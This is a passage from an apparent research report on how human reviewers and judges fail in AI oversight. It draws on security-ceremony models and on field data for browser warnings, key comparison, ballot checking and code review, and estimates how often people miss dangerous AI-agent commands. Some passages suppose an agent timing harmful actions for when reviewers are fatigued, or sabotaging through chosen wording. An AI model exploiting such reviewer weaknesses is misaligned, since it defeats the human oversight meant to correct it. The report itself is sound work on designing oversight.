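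Similar slips could occur when an AI agent asks for approval. A reviewer might approve the wrong one of two open requests, answer after the agent has changed its plan, or not answer at all. If the reviewer doesn't answer, the outcome depends on whether the software waits or goes ahead, which an analyst who modelled only correct reviewers might never check. Mutations are less useful for debate, where a judge can perform every step correctly and still pick the wrong winner. An analyst could represent this by replacing one verdict with another, but the model would not show which questions cause the mistake.

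### Combinations of weaknesses

A design may withstand each human weakness separately but fail when two occur together. Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann (2022), in *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies*, check for this systematically. They describe four human threats: a "chatty" person reveals information, a "cocky" one gives objects away, a receipt forger prints false receipts, and an object forger copies physical objects. Some of these acts are deliberate, so the model covers more than errors. The threats form 16 combinations, from none to all four, arranged in a lattice with each set above its smaller subsets.

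If a property fails against one combination, it also fails against every larger one, and if it holds, it also holds against every smaller one. The analyst can therefore look for the largest combinations the property withstands without testing all 16.

Bella and colleagues applied the method to bottle returns in Danish supermarkets, where a machine takes empty bottles and prints a voucher for the cashier to redeem. One property is that the cashier pays only if somebody has returned a bottle. In the Kvickly and Coop shops, vouchers of the same value from the same shop carried the same barcode number. The property held against chatty people, cocky people and object forgers together. It also held against object forgers and receipt forgers together, since neither had any information to copy. But a chatty customer and a receipt forger together broke it, because the forger could print as many vouchers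 as they liked from one revealed number. At Netto, where every voucher had its own number, the property held against all four threats.

The same method would work for human judges of AI, who may be inattentive, manipulated or incompetent. Each failure can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Suppose a reviewer has to type the name of the folder that a command will delete. This may make a skilled but distracted reviewer notice the danger. A careful reviewer who doesn't understand the command may ask a colleague. But a reviewer who is both distracted and unskilled types the name without noticing the danger or asking anyone. Testing the design against one weakness at a time would miss this case.

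The method covers only the threats on the list, and each new threat doubles the number of combinations. Bella and colleagues also assume that the machines always work as intended, so their analysis would miss the improvised responses that X-Men was built to explore.

### Adding probabilities

None of these models can distinguish rare mistakes from common ones. A step towards doing so was to represent how a person's state of mind changes as they use a system. Bella and Coles-Kemp's *Layered Analysis of Security Ceremonies* describes people who are cautious when they start registering with a website. If the site explains its privacy policy, they may become confident and register. If it forces them to tick a box, they become puzzled, and may then register anyway, give up or ask for an explanation. The model shows these paths but not how many people take each one.

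Probabilistic models assign a probability to every step. One part of such a model describes how events change the person, for example whether rejecting a security warning leaves them more alert or more indifferent. Another part gives the probability of each choice on the screen. The simplest versions give a cautious person and an indifferent one the same probability of making each choice, which loses much of the benefit of modeling how the person changes.

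An invented example shows what a better version could add. Suppose an alert reviewer refuses 90% of harmful commands and a tired one refuses 30%. Each harmless prompt has a 2% chance of tiring an alert reviewer, who then stays tired. After 50 harmless prompts, the chance that a reviewer who started alert is still alert is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of refusing a harmful command is 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3, or about 52%. After 200 prompts, the chance of refusal falls to about 31%. A single average refusal rate would not show this decline, and an AI agent that could choose when to act would wait until the reviewer was likely to be tired.

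Quamara and Viganò rightly object that statistical methods need data from each application and may not give definite guarantees. Tamarin can prove that no attack exists in its model, while a probabilistic analysis gives a rate that is only as reliable as the observations it is based on. But the analyst needs a rate if the guarantee can tolerate a few errors.

### Four models of an AI judge

Proposals for AI oversight use simpler models, because a judge's task is usually to answer a question rather than carry out a series of steps. UK AISI uses a human oracle that gives each possible answer a probability. The models differ in how far the judge's answers may depart from the truth.

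**Always right.** This judge is the infallible user discussed earlier and the oracle in the debate theorems. The model is still a sensible place to start, because better judges cannot fix a protocol that fails with a perfect one. For example, Basin and colleagues found that Sound-Proof, a login method that compares the background noise picked up by a phone and a computer, cannot protect a bank transfer made on an infected computer, even if the customer does everything right. Obfuscated arguments likewise defeat some debates whose judge never errs. But a proof that works only for a perfect judge gives no reason to rely on a real one.

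The **randomly wrong** model assumes that all errors are random and independent, which makes it easy to work with. It fits separate raters answering questions that nobody has selected to mislead them. It fits poorly when people share a bias, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI outputs may also have more similar faults than the work of different people, because the systems share weights, data and training. A reviewer who misses a flaw in one output may then miss the same flaw in hundreds.

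One model assumes the judge is **wrong on up to an ε share of questions**, without specifying which ones. It suits a judge whose blind spots nobody can list. The most similar model of a user is the skilled human who makes a fixed number of slips, because the analyst must allow for those slips happening anywhere. In UK AISI's version of debate, the opponent may rewrite the judge's answers on up to an ε share of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, a claim wins only if some argument for it holds up whichever answers the opponent rewrites.

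A low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough, because training can change which questions the judge sees. If a judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and training steers half of all disputes into that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time.

Even a small ε can be too harsh an assumption. Wei Dai, commenting on UK AISI's proposal, compared the human judge to an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. If ε is a share of all programs and the debate is about one of them, the questions that bear on that program are such a tiny fraction of the total that the opponent can rewrite all the oracle's answers to them. The honest debater then wins only if she can prove the claim without the oracle. This assumes that the opponent chooses what to rewrite after seeing the question, but an AI system in a real debate would have seen it too.

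Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions whose right answers nobody knows. One reply was to compare ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams that take more time, though this requires knowing the mix of questions. Another was to raise ε until the AI systems stop making useful progress, then lower it a little. This second approach would find the largest error rate the method can tolerate, but it wouldn't show that real judges stay below that rate.

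**A judge who is wrong wherever an opponent chooses** corresponds to the untrained human. The judge has blind spots before a debate begins, and a persuasive system may also cause mistakes on questions the judge would otherwise have answered correctly, so past accuracy doesn't limit future errors. If nothing restricts the opponent's choice, the judge's verdicts carry no information, and no training method that depends on them can be safe. The only remaining protections are those that work regardless of the verdict, such as a limit on what one approval can trigger.

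That result might tempt designers to remove people from security, which Viganò argues against in *Formal Methods for Socio-technical Security*. A milder remedy is to add rules about how people behave, as Basin and colleagues do. For example, an analyst might assume that the judge can always be fooled about a program's purpose but never about whether two short numbers match. Each rule makes more designs provable, but it also needs evidence that people keep to it when someone is trying to talk them out of it.

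### Matching the model to the setting

| Model of a user | Mistakes allowed | Closest model of an AI judge | Where it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible | None | Always right | Finding faults in the protocol itself | Proves nothing about real judges |
| Probabilistic | Slips with a known chance, which may depend on the person's state | Randomly wrong, if the slips are independent | Repeated judgments on questions that nobody chose to mislead | Needs data from similar use and can miss shared mistakes |
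| Skilled | A fixed number of slips | Wrong on an unknown ε share | Judges with blind spots that nobody can list | ε is hard to measure, and even a small one may block true claims |
| Rule-based | Anything the rules do not forbid | Wrong wherever an opponent chooses, except on protected questions | Simple checks that people can keep up under pressure | Assumes that nobody ever breaks a rule |
| Untrained | Anything | Wrong wherever an opponent chooses | Strong manipulation and severe harm | Most guarantees fail |
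| Mutations | Skipped, replaced, added or reordered actions | No close match; covers slips in giving a verdict | Approval procedures with several steps | False alarms, and little insight into wrong verdicts |
| Threat lattice | Every combination of listed weaknesses | No single match; compares several kinds of judge | Designs that face more than one weakness | Work grows with each weakness, and unlisted ones stay hidden |

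The right model depends less on the judge than on what selects the questions. If a coding assistant has no tendency to deceive, its user's mistakes are mostly lapses, and a probabilistic model with a few mutations describes them well. If the developers fear that the assistant may attempt sabotage, they have to assume that it will choose its timing and wording, so the same user calls for an opponent-chosen model. Debate needs the harsher models from the start, because training rewards each system for whatever wins the judge's verdict.

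An analyst can start by assuming a perfect judge, since a design that fails even then needs a new protocol. The analyst can then assume an untrained judge, and if the design still holds, it needs no further study of people. Most designs work with the perfect judge but not with the untrained one. For these, the analyst looks for the weakest assumption that still makes the proof work, such as "reviewers compare the folder on the screen with the one they named" or "judges are wrong on at most 2% of the questions that reach them". An experiment could refute either of these assumptions, but it could not refute "the judge is good".

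## Estimating attention: security warnings and repeated approvals

Web browsers offer the best record of how often people heed a sign of danger, because browser makers can count what millions of users do when a warning appears. An analyst needs the miss rate, which is the false acceptance rate applied to warnings: the share of truly dangerous cases in which the person carries on. It includes both people who overlooked the sign and people who saw it and carried on, since the harm is the same. Most studies instead report the share of *all* warnings that people dismiss, which includes false alarms they were right to dismiss.

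### Signs that people have to look for

Some security signs don't interrupt anyone. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University and asked them to log in to its website several times. Software on the laptop made the connection look less safe each time, first by removing the padlock and "https" from the browser window. At the next login it also replaced the picture each customer had chosen to show that the site was genuine with a notice about an upgrade. At the last login it replaced the password page with a full-page warning that recommended leaving the site.

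All 63 participants whose behaviour the researchers could verify typed in their passwords when the padlock was missing. When the picture was missing, 58 of 60 did so, although the bank had repeatedly told its customers not to. The full-page warning stopped more people, but 30 of 57 still went past it.

Some people may notice a missing padlock even though none of the 63 did. If 4.6% of people noticed, a sample of 63 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. But a guarantee can't rest on a check that at most one person in twenty performs.

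The experiment also tested how much the stakes matter. Some participants used their own accounts, while others played a doctor with an invented account. The full-page warning failed to stop 8 of the 22 people using their own accounts (36%) and 22 of the 35 role players (63%). Telling 17 of the role players that their character cared about security did not help, and 12 of them went past the warning. The groups were small and mostly students, and the earlier clues may have made people suspicious. Even so, studies with nothing at stake probably overstate how careless people are.

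One participant went past the full-page warning, which was correct, because their chosen picture had reappeared behind it. Several companies had told customers that the picture meant it was safe to log in. A green tick from an automated checker could similarly reassure someone reviewing an AI agent's work into dismissing a correct warning.

Other research on browser security indicators has reached similar conclusions. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, cite an eye-tracking study in which none of 16 people looked at the padlock or the certificate while browsing normally. Shelton, Walker and Schechter (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested the display of a website owner's verified identity in a far larger field experiment and concluded that such indicators are not effective.

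### Interrupting people, in the laboratory and at home

A warning that blocks the page is harder to overlook. In *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), 100 people looked up information on their bank's website and on a university library's. Each site triggered a warning that the browser could not confirm the site's identity. According to Akhawe and Felt's summary, 90% of participants continued to the bank's site with Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7, and 55% did with Firefox 3, which had a more forbidding warning. Participants were only slightly more cautious with the bank than with the library, where 95% continued with Firefox 2, 100% with Internet Explorer 7 and 60% with Firefox 3.

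When another team repeated the study, 80% continued past the warning to the bank's website in a later version of Firefox. But more than 40% of these participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by counting what people did on their own computers. In May and June 2013 they collected 25.4 million warnings from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage data. These are the shares that users dismissed:

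| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot confirm a secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The rates for harmful and fake sites come close to true miss rates, because nearly all of those warnings were correct. They are much lower than security researchers had expected from the laboratory results. The rates for insecure connections are harder to interpret. Such a warning can mean that someone is intercepting the traffic, but more often the website's owner has misconfigured the site, so a user who dismisses the warning may be careless or may have judged the situation correctly.

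The large gap between the browsers comes partly from how warnings were counted. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again each time. Suppose someone turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. That person dismisses one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox, but nine of ten (90%) in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users dismiss warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this restriction could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

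Chrome users dismissed 82% of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate, so at least some of them responded to the content. Still, nearly half of the users who went past the browser's connection warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and almost nobody opened the explanation.

Technical skill did not reliably help. Firefox users on Linux, who tend to be more technical, dismissed 35% of warnings about fake sites, compared with 9% for Firefox users on Windows. The Linux users may have been confident they could handle the risk, but Linux gives no special protection against a fake login page. This matters for AI agents because many of the people approving their commands are programmers.

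### A redesign that changed behaviour more than understanding

Google then tried to write a connection warning that people would understand and obey. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced technical language with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.) They tested the wording with 7,537 survey responses. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or might put harmful software on the computer. With the new text, 49% chose correctly, compared with 38% for Chrome's old text. Guessing would have given 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the warning appeared on a bank's website. Only 18% picked bank statements, and most chose an answer that also included unrelated files on their own computer.

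The new design had a much larger effect than the new words. It made the button for leaving the page bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". In a field experiment with more than 4,000 warnings for each version, people heeded 30.9% of the old warnings, 32.1% of those with only the new text, and 58.3% of those with both the new text and the new design. After Chrome adopted the new version for everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't explain the gain.

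This is good for safety, but it is not evidence that people judged the warnings better. The new design pushed everyone towards the cautious choice, whether or not they understood the danger. Felt and colleagues did not know which warnings concerned real attacks, so they could not tell whether people had become better at recognising them.

For approval prompts, it matters whether a new design helps people recognize harmful commands or just makes them refuse more often. If an AI agent proposed 1,000 commands, five of them harmful, and a new design raised the refusal rate from 31% to 58% for harmful and harmless commands alike, it would stop one or two more harmful commands and about 270 more harmless ones. Web users can tolerate a false alarm once a month, but a programmer dealing with hundreds of needless refusals would probably switch the prompts off.

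### Browser warnings today

Later browser research has focused on showing fewer warnings. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, varied how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to ignore a connection warning, from a single browsing session to three months. Across 1.6 million warnings, the share that people heeded ranged from 56% to 70% depending on this setting alone. Part of the difference may come from how warnings are counted, as in the example of the nine visits, because a browser that remembers decisions shows fewer warnings about sites the user already trusts. But a user who wrongly trusts a site during an attack stays exposed until the decision expires, and Chrome's developers settled on a limit of one week.

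Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings at the moment they appeared. People gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring them, and no single failing accounted for most of the bad decisions. One redesign is therefore unlikely to prevent the bad decisions that remain.

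Chrome has since begun asking all users by default before it opens an unencrypted connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) explained in *HTTPS by default* how Google would avoid wearing users out. Chrome doesn't warn about private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, or repeat the warning for an insecure site that the user visits regularly. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. These figures measure how often the warning interrupts people, not how often they heed it, but they show that Google, which has a decade of field data, now interrupts its users sparingly.

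### Habituation

Habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly, is the main reason to ration warnings. It can happen without the person deciding to stop caring. Anderson and colleagues repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. According to Weinberger and Felt, the brain did less visual processing of a warning after one earlier exposure, and much less after thirteen.

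*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) combined brain scans with a field experiment, because scans cannot show whether people go on to make worse decisions. In the scans, attention to the warnings declined over a five-day working week but partly recovered between days. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. In the field experiment, people installed phone apps over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions some apps requested. They heeded fewer of these warnings over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings changed their appearance.

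False alarms are a separate problem. If a warning has been wrong many times, ignoring it is partly reasonable, and changing its appearance doesn't make it more trustworthy. In one study of warnings about PDF downloads, 55 of 120 participants said they disregarded the warnings because they had become desensitised. Chrome users went past the most common kind of connection error fastest, which may be because they had become desensitised to it, because it was most often harmless, or both.

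Malkin and Egelman found that habituation was not the dominant failure, probably because people rarely see browser warnings. Felt and colleagues found that most Chrome users saw at most one connection warning a month, which leaves plenty of time for attention to recover. The user of a coding assistant may see dozens of approval prompts in an afternoon, so the laboratory findings on repetition probably apply better to that user than the browser surveys do.

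### Rare targets

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely found a tool stopped searching sooner and were more willing to answer that there was none.

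Researchers have disputed the cause. Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of the misses were slips of the hand by people who had fallen into a rhythm of pressing the "no" key. When their volunteers could correct the last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later gave people the same chance with more cluttered, baggage-like pictures, but they still failed to notice many rare targets. In 2013 Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues also found the effect in newly trained airport screeners, which helps to explain why airports add images of fake weapons to the real scans.

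Repetition and rarity are different problems, and an approval prompt can have both. Habituation makes a reviewer look less closely at a prompt that resembles the last hundred. When those hundred commands were all fine, the low-prevalence effect also makes a reviewer who does look stop too soon. Making the AI agent safer reduces the number of harmful commands, but could also raise the share that the reviewer misses. Suppose an improvement cuts harmful commands from 100 to 10 in every 1,000, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 30% as a result. The number that get through falls from 10 to 3. The improvement is still worthwhile, but the reduction is 70% rather than the 90% expected if the miss rate had stayed the same.

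### How often people approve what AI agents propose

Figures on AI agents come mostly from Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reported Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic later gave the 97% mentioned earlier. The two numbers may cover different users and periods, so they don't establish a trend. Anthropic calls the effect of clicking through so many requests "approval fatigue."

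These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful reviewer should also approve almost everything. Suppose one command in 200 is harmful. An ideal reviewer, who refuses every harmful command and nothing else, approves 99.5% of all commands. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random approves fewer, 97%.

According to Anthropic, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. So these users don't just agree to whatever appears on the screen. They may read plans more carefully, but the gap could also arise because plans give them more to object to. People may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and they have less reason to do that with a single routine command.

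Measuring a miss rate requires showing people commands known to be harmful. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers did this, and its result amounts to a miss rate of 86.4%. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Their performance also fell with repetition. They approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Shorter sessions would not be enough to make testers reliable, because most approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts.

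The main doubt about these figures is that the testers had little to lose. Among Schechter's bank customers, the miss rate for people using their own accounts was 0.58 times the rate for role players. Applying that ratio to the testers' 86.4% miss rate gives a rough estimate of 50%. This is only an illustration, because a bank login in 2007 is a poor model for a coding session, but it suggests that a real developer might miss half of such commands rather than six in seven.

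Many users also set up their tools to skip prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission prompts altogether. If harmful commands were spread evenly across sessions and people missed half of those they were asked to approve, the overall miss rate would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63%. An experiment that measures only how people answer prompts would leave out this part of the risk.

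### What miss rate to assume

Estimates of the share of people who dismiss a signal that interrupts them cover nearly the whole range from 5% to 95%. The lowest, under 5%, is for Internet Explorer's warnings about harmful downloads and comes from a Microsoft employee cited by Akhawe and Felt.

| Signal | Share who carry on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that is nearly always right | Under 5% to 23% | Browser use in the field |
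| Connection warning with many false alarms | 30% to 70%, including people who were right to carry on | Browser use in the field |
| Full-page warning during a simulated attack on one's own bank account | 36% | 22 people in a laboratory |
| Approval prompt early in a session | About 83% | Paid testers, nothing of their own at stake |
| Approval prompt after 50 or more others | About 95% | Paid testers, nothing of their own at stake |

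Frequent false alarms, frequent repetition and rare real dangers raise the miss rate. A personal stake and a prominent safe option lower it, although a prominent safe option also leads people to refuse harmless things. Expertise could raise or lower it, because experts recognise more dangers but may also trust themselves to handle them.

A coding assistant's permission prompts combine most of the unfavourable conditions. For a guarantee that relies on them, it is reasonable to start by assuming that reviewers miss 50% to 95% of dangerous commands, with the upper end applying to long sessions. To assume a 10% miss rate, a developer would have to make the prompts about as rare and reliable as a browser's warnings about harmful software, then test reviewers with known dangerous commands and show that they stop nine out of ten.

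## Estimating accuracy in deliberate checks: keys, ballots and code

Permission prompts interrupt people who want to get on with other work, but some guarantees make checking a task in itself, such as comparing two codes, reading a printed ballot or reviewing a program. People can be much more accurate at these tasks than at responding to warnings. A check succeeds only if the person completes four steps: starting it, perceiving that something is wrong, understanding what that means, and acting on it. The chance of success is the product of the four probabilities, each measured among people who completed the earlier steps. Someone who manages each step 80% of the time completes all four only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. An experiment that makes everyone start the check measures only the other three steps, so its success rate can be higher than the rate in normal use.

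### Comparing keys

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the sender's and recipient's phones can read them. Each phone needs the other's public key, a long number that locks messages so that only the matching private key can unlock them. The phones normally get these keys from the company's server. An attacker who controls the server can give each of two friends a false key in place of the other's, then read their messages and pass them on, much as the attacker in Ellison's example sat between a customer and a bank.

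A fingerprint is a short code computed from a public key. If the friends compare fingerprints in person or over the phone and the codes match, they can be confident that nobody has swapped the keys. WhatsApp joins both fingerprints into one 60-digit number, which should be the same on both phones. In 2018, the Dutch police decrypted 258,000 messages from an encrypted messenger called IronChat, most likely by changing its users' keys. *Exploring User-Centered Security Design for Usable Authentication Ceremonies* (Fassl, Gröber and Krombholz, 2021) points out that the users could have discovered this by checking one another's keys.

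An attacker can't realistically produce a key with exactly the right fingerprint, but can generate huge numbers of keys and choose one whose fingerprint looks similar. In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would notice the difference. They showed 1,047 online workers pictures of a business card and a phone, each displaying a fingerprint, and asked whether the two matched. In each attack, 80 of the fingerprint's 112 bits were correct, including those at the beginning and end, where people often look first. Each participant made 40 scored comparisons, four of which were attacks.

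Participants missed 10.4% of attacks on hexadecimal codes, which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F and are common in security tools. They missed 6.3% when the codes contained only digits, and 3.0% when software turned the codes into nonsense sentences such as "That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer." All the formats offered the same level of security. Comparisons took 9 to 13 seconds on average, depending on the format, and people rejected matching codes less than 3% of the time.

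However, the conditions favoured the participants. One comparison in ten was an attack, whereas most messaging users will probably never face one. In a pilot study, people who saw attacks more often also detected more of them, which fits the low-prevalence effect in baggage searches. All participants knew that the task concerned security and had to compare the codes. Dechand and colleagues stress that they did not test whether people would compare codes in practice.

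Other designs gave much worse results. *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan and colleagues, 2017) tested eight formats, some of them pictures, with 661 people. A simulated attack succeeded 6% of the time in the best configuration and 72% in the worst. Users did poorly when they had to pick the matching fingerprint from a list. SafeSlinger, an app for exchanging contact details, uses such a list so that users can't continue without making a choice. A likely weakness is that the attacker's near match looks more like the right answer than the other options do, so a user who picks it feels that the check has succeeded. An approval screen that asked a reviewer to pick out the requested command could fail in the same way.

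Many messaging users never compare keys, and those who try may fail. In one survey of Iranian Telegram users, only 29.6% had ever compared keys in a text conversation. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021) reports that 21 of 28 computer science students in a 2016 study of Signal by Schröder and colleagues could not verify the other person's key. When Herzberg and colleagues instructed people to verify keys in four popular apps, 56.5% failed, according to Fassl and colleagues.

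Better instructions can greatly increase the share of people who complete a check. In *Is That You, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues told pairs of people about possible threats to their messages and left them to find the check in WhatsApp, Viber or Facebook Messenger. Only 14% completed it. In a second phase, the researchers also explained why the check was important, and 79% completed it.

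Combining these results suggests that getting more people to complete the comparison would help more than changing the codes. If 14% of people complete it and hexadecimal codes reveal 89.6% of attacks, the chance of catching an attack is 0.14 × 0.896, or about 13%. Switching to sentences raises the chance only to about 14%, while keeping the hexadecimal codes and explaining the check raises it to about 71%. The two studies used different people and screens, so the exact figures are only illustrative, but the difference between the two improvements is too large to depend on them.

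The check also presents a social obstacle because it needs two people. Someone may feel awkward asking a friend to prove that nobody is intercepting their conversation, or embarrassed at not knowing how the feature works. Fassl and colleagues worked with potential users to design alternatives to Signal's check. In an online test with 131 people, a version modelled on a combination lock helped participants better understand which attackers the check would stop, but the researchers could not show that it was easier or more pleasant to use.

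### Ballots that do not match the vote

A ballot-marking device prints the candidates a voter chooses on a touch screen onto a paper ballot. A scanner counts the paper ballots, and officials can check its count by hand. But a recount cannot reveal that the device printed the wrong name. Only the voter knows what the ballot should say, so the guarantee depends on voters reading their printed ballots.

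For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They altered real voting machines to misprint one of the 13 contests on every ballot, and told the 241 participants only that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds. An exit survey then asked voters whether they had noticed anything odd.

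Ninety-one people voted without any extra help or reminder. Of these, 36 looked at their ballots, 7 correctly described the error in the survey and 6 told a poll worker. As a chain, that is:

36/91 × 7/36 × 6/7 = 0.40 × 0.19 × 0.86 = 6.6%

The survey can't separate perceiving the error from understanding it, so the middle term covers both. The calculation also assumes that everyone who told a poll worker had looked and had described the error correctly.

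Of the 85 people who did not report the error, 55 never looked, 29 looked without identifying it, and one identified it but did not tell anyone. Most of the failures occurred at the first step. But even if everyone had looked, only 0.19 × 0.86, or 17%, would have reported the error at the same later rates, because so few of those who looked found it.

One of the reminders illustrates this limit. When a poll worker told voters at the scanner that the paper ballot was the official record of their vote, 92% looked at it. If they had looked no more carefully than other voters, about 15% (0.92 × 0.19 × 0.86) would have reported the error, and 16% did. That is only 4 of 25 people, but it suggests that the reminder made more people look without making them look more carefully.

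Less direct reminders were less effective. A sign above the scanner had no significant effect, and 11 of the 30 voters in that test did not notice it. A poll worker's request before voting did not significantly raise reporting either. By the time the ballot was printed, voters had finished what they came to do and could easily forget a request made several minutes earlier.

Giving voters a list to compare with their ballot worked much better. Bernhard and colleagues gave some participants a list of candidates to vote for, which they could keep until the end. When a poll worker also asked whether they had carefully reviewed each selection, 18 of 21 (86%) reported the error. Without a list, 13% reported it when asked the same question. This supports the comparison rule that Basin and colleagues used for bank transfers, where the customer has a note of the intended payment. The researchers chose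 the candidates on the list at random, which may have made people unusually careful, and they did not test lists that voters had written themselves.

In the survey, 44 voters mentioned a discrepancy, and five of them thought they might have caused it, although the machine was at fault every time. Three participants said they would not know what to do about a wrong ballot in a real election. Others did not see why the paper needed checking. One told a poll worker, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." A person reviewing an AI agent's work could similarly notice a strange file and wrongly assume that a colleague had put it there.

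### What people can do and what they do

Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) were more hopeful about voters. For *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, they ran a mock election with 108 people and altered every printed ballot. Only 25 people (23.1%) looked at the printout, but 19 of them (76%) found at least one change, so the overall detection rate was 17.6%. Of the 89 people who found no change, 83 had not looked at all. Repeated spoken and on-screen reminders raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. The researchers concluded that the main problem was motivation and education rather than the limits of human perception.

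The 76% detection rate among those who looked is far higher than the 19% in Ann Arbor, but the task was easier. All the Houston voters had a list of candidates throughout. On some ballots 40% of the votes were wrong, and a voter succeeded by finding any one of the changes. The figure is therefore a poor estimate for a voter who has no list and only one altered contest to find.

A later Houston experiment removed the first step. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, told 64 people to find any differences between the printed ballot and their votes. Across 1,440 contests, participants missed three changes and raised one false alarm, for an accuracy of 99.8%. Most of the contests were unaltered, so the miss rate is more informative than the accuracy. If the experimental groups were equal in size, the ballots contained 224 changes, and participants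 missed about 1.3% of them.

The participants spent an average of 57 seconds on a ballot with 5 contests and 226 seconds on one with 40, which is nearly 6 seconds per contest on the longer ballot. Real voters are much quicker. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks in a real polling place, where half the voters did not inspect their ballots and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests. At the Houston participants' pace, that ballot would have taken about 100 seconds.

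Counting everyone who looked therefore overstates how many people started a check. The same is true in Ann Arbor, where a two-second glance counted as looking. People there who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing and submitting the ballot, compared with 43 seconds for those who missed it. The low detection rate among people who looked may have more to do with how many of them were really checking than with eyesight or memory.

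Both groups of researchers can be right. People can find almost every error if they know that finding errors is the task, have a record of the correct answers and take enough time. Without those conditions, most errors get through. A guarantee can use the Houston miss rate only if its design supplies the same conditions every time. (An election needs less from each voter if officials can pool reports from many of them.)

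### Finding flaws in code

Voters and messaging users know the correct answer or can look it up. Code reviewers often have nothing to compare the program with, so they must recognise a flaw from their own knowledge of what can go wrong. This makes problems much harder for them to notice, even when they have clearly started the check.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some apparent differences in skill may have been differences in how readily people reported a suspicion.

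These developers knew they were looking for security flaws. In everyday work, reviewers may be thinking about whether the code is readable or does what its author intended. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found that asking developers to focus on security made them much more likely to detect a vulnerability, but adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. A prompt can apparently change what reviewers look for, but a checklist doesn't necessarily help them recognise a vulnerability.

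AI agents now submit many of their changes as pull requests, proposals that a reviewer can accept or reject. Reviewers report being stricter with these than with human work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. They found that 64.9% had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving one. Respondents were also more likely to work through critical cases themselves rather than rely on tests.

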